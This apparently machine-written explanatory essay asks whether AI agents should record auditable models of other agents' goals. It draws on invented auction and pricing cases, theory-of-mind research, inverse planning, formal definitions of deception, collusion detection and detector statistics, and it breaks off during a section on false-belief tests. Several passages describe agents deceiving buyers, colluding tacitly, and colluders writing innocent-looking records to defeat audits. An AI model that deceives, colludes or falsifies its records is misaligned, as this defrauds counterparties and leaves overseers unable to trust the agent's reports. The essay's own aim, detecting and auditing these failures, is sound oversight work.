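# Should AI agents be required to represent other agents' goals explicitly so that they can be audited?

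## What the requirement would mean

An AI agent is a program that acts toward a goal, observes the results of its actions, and adjusts. Most agents now consist of a large language model and code that writes the model's prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness. Agents increasingly bid against other agents, bargain with them or share out work, and each one acts on some representation of the others' goals, information and next actions. That representation is usually encoded in a neural network or scattered through pages of free text, where it is hard to inspect.

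One proposed remedy is to require agents to record their understanding of other agents' goals in a form that an auditor can read. An audit here means checking, during or after a run, whether agents did what their operators authorised and why they acted as they did. The requirement is meant to make collusion, deception and misunderstanding between agents easier to find. Incidents in 2026 in which agents worked together without permission have made this a practical concern.

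### A purchase that went wrong

Firms already delegate purchasing to AI agents. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026). Amazon's cloud marketplace now lets companies give an agent a budget and rules and leave it to buy software (Shao, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, 2026).

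In an invented case, a wholesaler auctions 200 boxes of surgical gloves every week. Each auction has a trial round, in which everyone can see the bids, and then a binding round of sealed bids. The highest bidder pays what it bid. Three agents take part under bidder numbers. North and South belong to the same hospital chain but have separate budgets, and Clinic belongs to a competing group of clinics. Gloves normally sell for about 55 dollars a box. This week the trial bids are 58 from North, 60 from South and 61 from Clinic. The wholesaler's selling agent then messages all three that it expects the winning bid to be near 80. In the binding round North bids 82, South bids 79, and Clinic drops to 54. The hospital chain pays 16,400 dollars for gloves that normally cost about 11,000.

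The chain's auditor has the bids, the message and the invoice, and there may be no other records. In *Market-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models compete as retailers, the prompt for the purchasing stage limits the agent's output to a quantity and a price for each item, and adds "No prose." An agent following those instructions leaves two whole numbers per item and no record of what it thought the other bidders were doing.

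The auditor should check whether North can do basic arithmetic before looking for bad intent. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and 0.0% for the flagships. Simple arithmetic is enough to catch such contracts. A poor price may also simply reflect which vendor's model did the buying. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer kept on average 40% of the gains from trade with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

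Suppose, though, that North runs on a strong model. At least three accounts still fit the log.

North and South may each have taken the other for a competitor. That would be a coordination failure, in which agents that share a goal get a bad joint result because their expectations about one another are wrong or missing. Researchers often measure the damage as regret, the gap between the agents' result and what the best available actions would have achieved. With Clinic at 54, a single bid of 55 would have won, so in hindsight the regret is 27 dollars a box, or 5,400 dollars in total.

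The selling agent may instead have lied. Deception means intentionally causing or maintaining a belief in someone else that the deceiver thinks is false, in order to advance the deceiver's goal. If the selling agent expected a winning bid of about 60 but wrote 80 to push the price up, it deceived the bidders. If it honestly forecast 80, it did not deceive them, whether the forecast was wrong or helped bring about the price it predicted. The message and the loss are the same in both cases, which differ only in what the selling agent believed.

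The remaining account is collusion, where two or more agents jointly pursue an aim that their operator or the law does not allow. Clinic might have agreed to bid high in the trial round and then drop out in exchange for cheap gloves next month. Agents can also collude tacitly, without any communication or agreement. Two wholesalers' pricing agents might each learn from experience that the other matches every price cut, and both stop cutting.

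Real cases can combine collusion and deception. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an auction in which a seller's agents collude to deceive an honest buyer. They bid and comment to fake strong demand, so that the buyer infers that the item must be scarce.

### The record an agent might keep

Now suppose that North had to file an entry on every other bidder before each binding bid. Its entry on South, which it knew only as bidder 17, might have looked like this:

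| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Other agent | Bidder 17 |
| Supposed goal | Get all 200 boxes for a competing hospital |
| Supposed beliefs | Next week's delivery will be short. North thinks the delivery is on schedule. |
| Evidence | Trial bid of 60; selling agent's message about 80 |
| Confidence | 0.7 |
| Action that follows | Bid 82 for 200 boxes |

The auditor looks up bidder 17, finds that it is the chain's own South agent, and has a strong lead within a minute. The entry also shows that North based its confidence of 0.7 on one bid and one message from an interested party, which hardly justifies it. The auditor can check North's entry against South's entry on North, and against the selling agent's entry on the bidders if that agent wrote it honestly. The table is made up, but Li and colleagues have proposed a similar belief entry, with fields for strength, uncertainty, evidence, source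 reliability and susceptibility to manipulation.

We can use words like "believes" and "wants" here without settling whether software has a mind. Li and colleagues use "belief" as an engineering term for a commitment that a system stores and updates and that influences its actions. Describing the glove auction requires only that meaning.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to use them to predict or explain what they do. The term comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly, and because the system of inferences yields predictions about what others will do. *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001) quotes a later passage in which Premack asks whether the chimpanzee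 has a theory of mind.

An agent's other-agent model is whatever it holds, in any form, about another agent's goals, beliefs or likely actions. The model is explicit when the agent keeps it in a separate form that an auditor can read. North's entry contains beliefs of two orders. "Bidder 17 thinks next week's delivery will be short" is a first-order belief, something North thinks another agent believes. "Bidder 17 thinks that North thinks the delivery is on schedule" is a second-order belief, something North thinks another agent believes about someone's beliefs, in this case North's own. Deception and collusion often depend on second-order beliefs, because a lie works only if the liar has some idea of what its target already thinks the liar knows.

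### Four things "explicit" can mean

A rule that told developers to "represent other agents explicitly" would leave them to choose among at least four quite different pieces of engineering.

The easiest version to implement is a written record like North's. A language model can produce one on request, and the harness can timestamp it and withhold the bid until every field is filled in. But the model might fill in the record through a different process from the one that produced the bid. Faithfulness is the degree to which an agent's written reasons match what produced its action, and a complete record doesn't guarantee it.

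A structured belief store takes the bookkeeping away from the language model. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, built one for Werewolf, a party game in which three of nine players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to vote them out. For each player, a program outside the model keeps a set of probabilities about every other player's role. In the main version, each claim, vote or death shifts them by a rule that anyone can check:

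$$\mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = \mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{old}}) + w \cdot d \cdot c$$

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), w is the weight of that kind of event, d is the direction it points for the role in question, and c is how credible the observer finds the source. If the suspicion that a player is a werewolf is 1/3 and an event adds 1.0 to its logit, the suspicion rises to about 0.58. The researchers set the weights by hand, so an auditor can trace every change to a named event.

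The store can run in the background, where the agent never sees it, or the harness can paste a summary of it into the agent's prompt. A designer can ensure that the agent receives this summary before it acts, but getting the agent to act on it is harder. When Gao and colleagues told agents more forcefully to follow the store's top suspect, the share of actions that did so rose from 25% to 28%.

The idea of a separate trained module is older than today's language-model agents. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a neural network, ToMnet, trained only to watch other agents and predict their behaviour. One part, the character net, compressed an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers representing what sort of agent it was. A mental state net did the same for the episode in progress. A prediction net combined both with the current situation and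 gave probabilities for the agent's next step, the object it would go for and the places it would pass through. The agents were simple programs and trained networks moving around small grid mazes containing coloured objects.

To test whether the ToMnet had learned that agents can be mistaken, the researchers adapted the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, in which an object moves while somebody is not looking. An agent saw its preferred object but had to go elsewhere first, and in the meantime the objects sometimes swapped places. If the swap happened out of its sight, the agent still headed for the old spot. The ToMnet, which could see the whole maze, predicted this correctly, though its estimates of how far each agent could see were imprecise. In a broader test on ordinary mazes, it showed the same pattern even when its training had included no swaps.

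Putting the representation of other agents in a separate module does not guarantee that an auditor can read it. On the harder tasks, the researchers could see no structure in the character net's numbers until they added a penalty that forced the network to encode less information. Some of the numbers then tracked the type of agent and others its preferred object. The penalised network also sorted one group of agents into left-hand and right-hand wall followers, a difference the researchers had not known about, so the approach has some value. But to make the ToMnet state other agents' beliefs explicitly, they had to train it on belief reports from those agents, which few real competitors will supply.

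Outsiders can also try to decode an agent's picture of other agents from its network. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) looked for beliefs in the internal activity of language models. According to the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues, simple classifiers could separately identify what a character in a story believed and what was actually true, in two fairly small models. When the researchers shifted the models' internal activity along the directions the classifiers had found, performance on theory-of-mind questions changed. The textbook also describes a 2026 method by Gurnee and colleagues that matches directions in a model's internal activity to words the model is disposed to say. The great attraction of these methods is that they don't rely on the agent to report anything.

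A regulator could certainly require anyone who operates an agent to keep a written record, because the harness can enforce this whatever model is inside. It could also require a belief store, though that would be more expensive. An inspector could test whether the harness fetches the store's contents before each action, but that test would not show whether the contents made any difference. It would be odd to require a developer to supply a separate prediction module, since the module yields one network's guess about another, and it is probably better used as the supervisor's own tool. An agent cannot file decoding results itself, so a regulator would have to ask for access to the model's weights or internal activity, or require whoever holds them to run specified tests. A hospital chain that rents its model over the internet typically has access to neither the weights nor the internal activity.

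### Three questions about one record

Suppose North did file its entry on bidder 17. People who argue about the value of such entries often confuse three questions, and can easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another.

North may not have a model of other agents at all. It might simply bid two dollars above the last figure it read, which would also produce a bid of 82. The entry about a competing hospital would then be something North made up to fill in the form. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence: what a system does, what information its internal activity encodes, and whether that information affects what it does. Behavioural evidence is the easiest to collect and the weakest, but the auditor can strengthen it by rerunning the auction, telling North that bidder 17 is its sister agent, and seeing whether the bid changes. Causal evidence is much rarer.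 Van Duijn and colleagues knew of no study that had altered an agent's encoded beliefs about its partner while the two were interacting in a game.

An agent's model of another agent may be wrong. North's model of Clinic is wrong, and the entry is valuable because that mistake explains the loss. Checking a model's accuracy requires an independent source of truth. In Werewolf, the roles are revealed at the end, and Gao and colleagues found that the store's top suspect was a werewolf 68.6% of the time. That figure overstates the store's accuracy because it pools both camps, and werewolves know their own teammates. When only the good side had the store, the rate was 49.3%, against roughly 37.5% for a random pick. In commerce, nobody reveals the truth afterward. The best check on North's model of Clinic would be Clinic's own records, which belong to a competitor.

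An agent's record of another agent's goals may not show what it used to make its decision. In the main Werewolf experiment, the agents saw the store, but their actions exactly matched its top suspect only about 21% of the time. That figure is a lower bound on how often they used the store, because an agent might also use it to narrow the field or to speak more cautiously. The good side won 39% of games when agents saw the store, compared with 20.5% when the belief information was missing. Yet giving the store to the werewolves alone helped the good side more than giving it to the good side alone. This would not happen if agents simply benefited from the information they received, and Gao and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. In a clearer example from Rabinowitz and colleagues, agents reported their beliefs through an extra output to train the ToMnet, and these reports had no influence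 on what the agents did, however accurate they were. The direct test for North would be to change its entry from "competing hospital" to "sister agent" before it bids and see whether the bid changes.

Following Riemer and colleagues, van Duijn and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, which is correctly predicting what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own actions to it. An agent that correctly predicts that its rivals will bid no more than 54 and then bids 82 anyway shows literal but not functional theory of mind. An auditor who finds a sensible prediction next to a foolish action might conclude that the agent faked the record, but the agent may have made the prediction and failed to act on it.

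### Reading a detector's score

Much of the evidence on these questions comes as scores for detectors, and a few measures recur.

An activation probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal activity. To build one for North, a researcher would record the activity at one layer, a list h of perhaps several thousand numbers, in some hundreds of auctions against known competitors and as many alongside known sister agents. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that

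$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for competitors and near 0 for sisters. A value of 0.95 during the glove auction would suggest that North's network registered bidder 17 as a competitor, whatever North wrote on the form. Van Duijn and colleagues add two cautions. A powerful enough probe may learn to work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the model, and a model may never use the information that a probe can find in it.

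AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector gives a random guilty case a higher score than a random innocent one. Suppose two collusive deals score 0.9 and 0.6, and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The collusive deal scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a collusive deal with an honest one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

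A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. If one honest deal in ten looks strange enough to score above every collusive deal, and the other nine score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.90. But an auditor who wants to catch even one collusive deal must first review a tenth of all the honest ones. Many researchers therefore also report the share of guilty cases a detector catches when its threshold allows it to flag only, say, 1% of innocent ones. This measure, called recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, is zero in this example.

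A detector with decent recall can still leave auditors a lot of work. If 20 of 10,000 deals are collusive, a detector with 60% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 12 of the collusive deals and about 100 honest ones, so roughly nine in ten flags would be false.

All of these numbers rest on the assumption that the detector measures what it is named after. The degree to which a test or label does this is called its construct validity. If every competitor in the probe's training auctions happened to bid in dollars and every sister agent in euros, the "competitor" probe could score an AUROC of 1.0 on similar auctions by detecting only the currency. The sample record has the same weakness in its most important field. An agent that must enter a "supposed goal" for bidder 17 will enter one even if it had no view of bidder 17's goals before it was asked.

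## What theory says a model of another agent can reveal

An agent that has to record another agent's "supposed goal" can usually infer it only from the other's actions. An auditor who doubts the entry is in much the same position. There is a good deal of theory on how to infer goals from actions, and even more on why actions often aren't enough to identify them.

### From an action to a goal

The standard method is Bayesian inverse planning. Planning starts from a goal and produces actions, while inverse planning starts from the actions and works back to the goals that could have produced them. Baker and colleagues set out the framework in 2009 as a model of how observers read beliefs and goals from behaviour, according to *AutoToM* (2025). *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) gives the rule in one line:

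$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing anything. P(action | goal) is the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

To get P(action | goal), the observer imagines planning for that goal. A common formula, which *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses in an equivalent form, is

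$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta C_g(a')}}$$

where C is the cost of reaching goal g if the agent starts with action a. The number β expresses how rational the observer takes the agent to be. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and at a high β it nearly always picks the cheapest route.

In the glove auction, suppose North thinks bidder 17 either needs gloves this week (prior 0.2) or is only topping up its stock (prior 0.8). Bidder 17 can bid 55 or 60. Bidding 60 is two units of cost better than bidding 55 if it needs gloves, and two units worse if it is topping up. With β = 1, a bidder in need bids 60 with probability 0.88, and one topping up does so with probability 0.12. If bidder 17 bids 60, North multiplies each prior by the matching probability, gets 0.176 and 0.096, and raises its probability for "needs gloves" from 0.2 to 0.65. With β = 0.1, the same bid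 raises it only to 0.23. North's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how competent it assumes bidder 17 to be.

Bidder 17 might also bid 60 because it wrongly thinks next week's delivery will be short. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers goals and beliefs together. For each combination of a goal and a sequence of beliefs, the method multiplies the prior for the goal, the probability that events would have led to those beliefs, and the probability of each action given the goal and the belief the agent held just before it. It then sums the results over all possible states of the world. Inferring both goals and beliefs is more realistic, but it also increases the number of possible explanations for a single bid.

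The calculation compares only the candidates on the list. *AutoToM* automates part of the listing by proposing which mental variables matter in a situation and revising that choice. But if "sister agent from the same hospital chain" is not on North's list, no number of bids will raise its probability.

### Agents that model each other

So far North has been watching a bidder who isn't watching North. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) deals with agents that model each other. It builds on the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the usual mathematical description of an agent that must act without seeing the whole state of the world. Such an agent keeps a probability for every possible state, updates these probabilities after each observation, and picks the action with the best expected long-run reward. In an interactive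 POMDP, the agent also keeps probabilities over possible models of the other agents.

Some of these models are crude, such as one that assumes the other agent picks every action equally often. Others are "intentional" and assume the other agent has beliefs and preferences and chooses rationally. Intentional models can be nested, with one agent modeling another agent's model. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) defines this nesting by level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has first-order beliefs, which are about the goal and beliefs of a level-0 agent. A level-2 agent has second-order beliefs, which are about a level-1 agent, and so on.

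When North sees a single new price, it must work out, for every candidate model of South, what South would have done, how both agents' actions would have changed the auction, what South would then have seen, and how South would have revised its beliefs. North then shifts probability toward the candidates that best predicted the price. If South's beliefs include beliefs about North, North must repeat the whole procedure from South's point of view to work out how South would have revised them.

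With M candidate models at each level, solving the problem at level *l* means solving on the order of M^*l* ordinary POMDPs. Ten candidates give about 10 problems at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Solving even one POMDP is at least as hard as solving an NP-complete problem if the end date is fixed, and if there is no end date, no algorithm solves every case. An agent can't avoid these difficulties by nesting models without limit. A perfectly rational agent would have to model the other agent's model of itself, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting self-reference to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

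Designers can speed up computation by making simplifying assumptions about the other agent. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) assumes that the other agent plans as if everyone could see the full state of the world, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The approximation works best when the other agent has precise sensing and control, which makes it a poor fit for sealed bids.

A rule on records has to limit how many levels of nested beliefs an agent must record. The limit should probably be second-order beliefs, since many lies depend on them and each further level multiplies the work. An agent that stops at level 2 may still misread an opponent that reasons more deeply, but its record will then contain the mistake, which is useful to an auditor.

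### Which failures need a model of another agent

Deception requires a model of another agent, at least on the best-known formal definition. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates definitions by Ward and colleagues and applies them to a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats. A target sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller scores 2 points if the target does not attack, and 1 more for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Its best policy is always to defend, and the target's best reply is to attack only if it retreats. A weak signaller therefore scores 2 by defending, whereas an honest retreat would draw an attack and score 1.

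The definitions refer only to behaviour:

- An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. The target facing a weak signaller that defends therefore believes, wrongly, that the signaller is strong.
- An agent intends to cause an outcome if, roughly, it would have been content with another policy had the outcome been guaranteed. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and score 3. So it defends in order to prevent the attack.
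- One agent deceives another about something if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the matter, and the deceiver does not share that belief.

An agent can fail to share a belief without thinking it false, so the definition would also cover an agent that misleads others about things it never bothered to check.

A deceiver in this sense must choose its action because of how the target will respond, so it has some kind of model of the target, though that model can be very simple. Sahbane and colleagues trained their signaller by trial and error, and it learned the deceptive policy without a separate description of the target's mind. They also detected the deception without a written record, using a program that runs through every possible setting of the game and checks whether the signaller would change its policy if the target's decision were fixed.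 This works when the game is small enough to enumerate, but a real market is too large.

Pricing agents can collude tacitly without any model of each other's minds. Suppose two wholesalers use pricing agents, Mill and Harbour, to sell gloves that cost the wholesalers 50 dollars a box. Each agent can charge 60 or 58. Hospitals buy 1,000 boxes a week from whichever is cheaper, or 500 from each if the prices are equal. At 60 each, both earn 5,000 dollars a week. If Mill cuts to 58, it earns 8,000 for one week, then Harbour matches the cut and both earn 4,000 a week from then on. Mill could learn to stay at 60 from a table that records, for each pair of last week's prices, the average profit that followed each price it chose. Simple learning algorithms can reach high prices in roughly this way. Harbour's habit of matching cuts affects the averages, but so would a fall in demand, and the table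 does not separate the two. An explicit agreement is different because each party has to expect the other to keep its side.

A coordination failure often comes from a missing or wrong model, as when North and South each took the other for a competitor. The tiger game that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use shows the effect of a missing model. An agent faces two doors and gains 10 points for opening the one with a prize behind it, but loses 100 for opening the one with a tiger. It loses 1 point each time it listens, and listening identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After two growls from the left, an agent on its own can be 97% sure where the tiger is. If a second agent is present, the tiger moves at random whenever that agent opens a door. When the first agent treats this as noise, with each door opening 10% of the time, two growls make it only 95% sure, and the expected gain from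 opening the right-hand door falls from about 6.7 to 4.8. It also never learns from what the other agent does. An agent that models the other can listen for creaking doors and work out whether the tiger has moved. These two agents are not a team, but teammates that treat each other as noise lose information in the same way.

Records look most promising for investigating coordination failures, because agents that share a goal have little reason to falsify what they record. A blank entry is also informative if it shows that North had no model of South.

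### Good behaviour without an explicit model

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that an agent that handles others well need not contain a description of them for a rule to reveal. It can predict others perfectly without describing their mental states, for example by tracking a variable that always changes together with the one they actually consider. It can also adapt to them perfectly without predicting them as a separate step.

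In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, model-based methods predict what will happen and then plan, while model-free methods learn directly which action to take. Riemer and colleagues point out that both can express the same behaviour. Suppose an agent predicts Harbour's price and then chooses its own. Its choice is a function of what it has seen so far, so a second agent could store that function and look up each action. The two would behave identically in every situation, so no behavioural test could distinguish them, but only the first would have a prediction of Harbour's price to report.

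This argument is about what is possible and does not show that efficient agents will lack models. With two prices each, Mill and Harbour can produce more than a million different histories in ten weeks, and a network that handles them all well probably has to compress them into something like "Harbour matches cuts". *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) cites earlier work by Richens and Everitt, according to which an AI that can solve tasks in many environments can be formally described as using a causal model of the world. Even then, the model may exist only as a pattern in the network's weights. An agent may also not use its predictions. Some language models predict an opponent's next move in rock-paper-scissors and then don't play the move that beats it.

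Some agents perform well without keeping a separate model of other agents. If a rule required every agent to report other agents' goals, a separate reporting step would make up some of the entries. Making a separate model compulsory would shut out some agents that work well without one. It would be better to let an operator declare that its agent keeps no such model, and to audit that agent by its behaviour.

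### Three goals behind one price

Mill has now charged 60 dollars every week for a year, although it could undercut Harbour. At least three goals would explain this. Mill may want its own long-run profit, and a cut would bring in 3,000 dollars once but then lose 1,000 every week. It may have instructions to sell as many boxes as it can at a margin of at least 10 dollars, and a price of 58 would leave a margin of only 8. Or it may want the highest joint profit for both wholesalers, which is 10,000 dollars a week at 60 and 8,000 after a cut.

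The difference matters because pursuing a competitor's profit suggests an agreement. Wanting its own profit would make Mill at most a party to tacit collusion, and the margin rule is ordinary pricing that requires no view of Harbour. All three goals predict a price of 60 with the same probability, so inverse planning would leave the auditor's prior unchanged even after another year of ordinary weeks.

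Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the general problem of finding an agent's reward function, the numbers it tries to maximise, from its optimal behaviour. They found that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the underlying theorem. A policy π, which specifies an action for every state, is optimal exactly when for every alternative action a

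$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

R lists the reward in each state. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is the weight the agent gives to the next period relative to this one. The product of the inverse matrix and R is the total future reward from each state if the agent keeps to its policy. The inequality therefore means that the agent can never gain by switching to a for one step. Each inequality rules out some reward functions but leaves a region of others. A reward of zero in every state always satisfies the inequalities, because every action is then optimal.

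Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as Mill would choose the same way whether counting in dollars or cents. The ambiguity among the three goals above does matter, because they would lead to different choices in other circumstances.

An agent's goals are harder to infer from its behaviour when a second agent is involved. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) uses the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose to go after a stag or a hare. If both choose the stag, and this is an equilibrium, an observer learns only that neither would do better by switching alone. Each hunter's payoff if both chose the hare could be any number, so the observed behaviour is compatible with games that have quite different equilibria, including ones in which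 hunting the stag is best whatever the other hunter does.

These results all assume that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They described an agent as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour, possibly with errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If Mill charges 60, it might want profit and be good at getting it, want to lose money and be so bad at it that it always does the opposite, or want nothing and charge 60 by reflex.

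People usually resolve this sort of puzzle by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this fails here if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and planner together. Reversing both gives a pair about as simple as the original, and absurd pairs, such as one in which the agent wants exactly whatever it does, are close to the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated, because it has to specify which mistakes the agent makes and when. Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily help. The observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and these cannot come from observation alone.

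Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about human preferences, but their proof applies equally to Mill. Auditors rarely have only behaviour to go on, so the proof should worry them less than it might seem to. If Mill's prompt includes the words "maximise our profit", the auditor can reasonably set aside the theory that Mill is trying to lose money and failing. Ordinary errors are a bigger problem for the auditor.

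### What narrows the set

Suppose the auditor can rerun Mill under conditions the auditor chooses. In one run, Mill learns that this is Harbour's last week in the business, so Harbour cannot retaliate. In another, the manufacturer cuts the cost of a box to 45 dollars for everyone, so a price of 58 leaves a margin of 13.

| Mill's goal | Ordinary week | Harbour's final week | Cost falls to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
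| Its own long-run profit | 60 | 58 | 60 |
| Most sales at a margin of at least 10 | 60 | 60 | 58 |
| Joint profit with Harbour | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Two reruns separate all three goals. Amin and Singh proved a much more general result: if an experimenter can choose any rules for how actions change the state, a small number of experiments, growing only logarithmically, is enough to determine an optimal agent's reward function as fully as possible. The experiments can't determine the function's scale or zero point, or rule out that the agent cares about nothing.

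Extra assumptions help too. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume an agent that takes better actions more often but sometimes tries every action, so how rarely it takes an action shows how much worse it finds that action. Its behaviour in one environment is still not enough to recover its rewards. With ten states and two actions there are 20 unknown rewards, but the behaviour provides only ten independent numbers, because the two probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing information is how the agent weighs rewards now against rewards later. Observing the agent under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover the rewards up to a constant. Freihaut and Ramponi make a similar assumption for games, which ensures there is only one equilibrium.

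These remedies depend on the assumed link between goals and behaviour. Suppose Mill wants its own profit but doesn't believe Harbour is really leaving. It will charge 60 in all three runs, just as an agent that wants joint profit would, so its mistaken belief about a competitor will look like collusion. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which two agents observed in different environments are both approximately optimal under the exact opposite of their true reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any assumed link will always be somewhat wrong, at least for people, so the important question is whether a small error in the link leads to a small or a large error in the inferred goal.

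Bellot and colleagues asked how far an observer can predict an agent's behaviour in new circumstances, assuming it maximises expected reward and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it was observed. In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure also matters. The researchers construct two internal models of the world that fit everything an observer has seen. When the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, B succeeds 80% of the time and A 20% under one model, while B succeeds 40% of the time and A 80% under the other. The observed data are consistent with B's advantage over A, as the AI sees it, being anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

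Data from several environments tighten such bounds. But if the AI knows that something has changed but not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any future behaviour. Behaviour also cannot show whether the AI considers its decisions fair, under a common definition of fairness that compares a person's outcome with what it would have been if they had belonged to another group.

These limits strengthen the case for explicit records. If an auditor could infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, the auditor wouldn't need the agent's notes. But an auditor can't identify Mill's disbelief about Harbour from Mill's prices, whereas an honest entry would reveal it. The entry would only have to record accurately what Mill was acting on, even if Mill was wrong about Harbour.

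On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, to take the intentional stance toward a system is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals because doing so predicts what it will do. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. On this view, an entry such as "Mill wants joint profit" is a good description if it predicts Mill's prices better than the alternatives do, even if no goal is written down inside Mill. That is enough for an auditor who wants to forecast what Mill will do next, but it does not show whether a particular entry in Mill's record helped to cause a particular price.

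### What a flag is worth

Where collusion is rare, even a good check on records will raise mostly false flags, as the detector for collusive deals did. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 teams of agents collude. A check on their records catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 honest teams, or about 50. The share of flagged teams that really collude is

$$\frac{8}{8 + 49.5} \approx 14\%$$

The check is still useful. A team picked at random has a 1% chance of colluding, but with the check, investigators can look at 58 teams instead of 1,000 and expect to find most of the colluders.

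But colluding agents, or their operators, may know about the check. Mill can write that it is protecting a margin of 10 dollars, and in an ordinary week its prices won't contradict that. If colluders write innocent records and the check catches only 1 of the 10, the share of flagged teams that are colluding falls to 1 in 50.5, or about 2%. A clean result also becomes almost worthless, because a team that passes still has a 0.95% chance of colluding, compared with 0.2% when the check catches 8 and 1% before any check.

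A second check of a different kind, such as rerunning flagged teams in changed circumstances, can weed out many of the first check's false alarms. If it also catches 80% of colluding teams and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and its errors are independent of the first check's, about 72% of the teams that fail both are colluding. When the colluders' records look innocent, the figure is about 24%, and the first check misses nine of the ten colluding teams, so they never reach the second.

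## Tests of theory of mind in people and in language models

A vendor who wants auditors to trust an agent's entries about other agents can cite the underlying model's score on a theory-of-mind test. Psychologists have built such tests for children since the 1980s but still disagree about what they measure, and their doubts also apply when the tests are given to language models. Models may also fail to act on their own predictions, a weakness that testers rarely worry about in people.

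### Where will Sally look?

Suppose a chimpanzee expects another chimpanzee to search a basket for food. It may have worked out what the other one believes, or it may know that the food is in the basket and expect hungry animals to go where the food is. Dennett and others pointed out in 1978 that a good test needs the other chimpanzee to be wrong about where the food is, because the two explanations lead to different predictions only in that case. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) describes how psychologists turned this idea into a test for children.

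Wimmer and Perner introduced the false-belief test in 1983 with children aged three to nine, according to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. In the version that became standard, Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Four-year-olds tend to give the right answer, the basket, and younger children tend to get it wrong. Many psychologists concluded that children start to understand beliefs at about the age of four.

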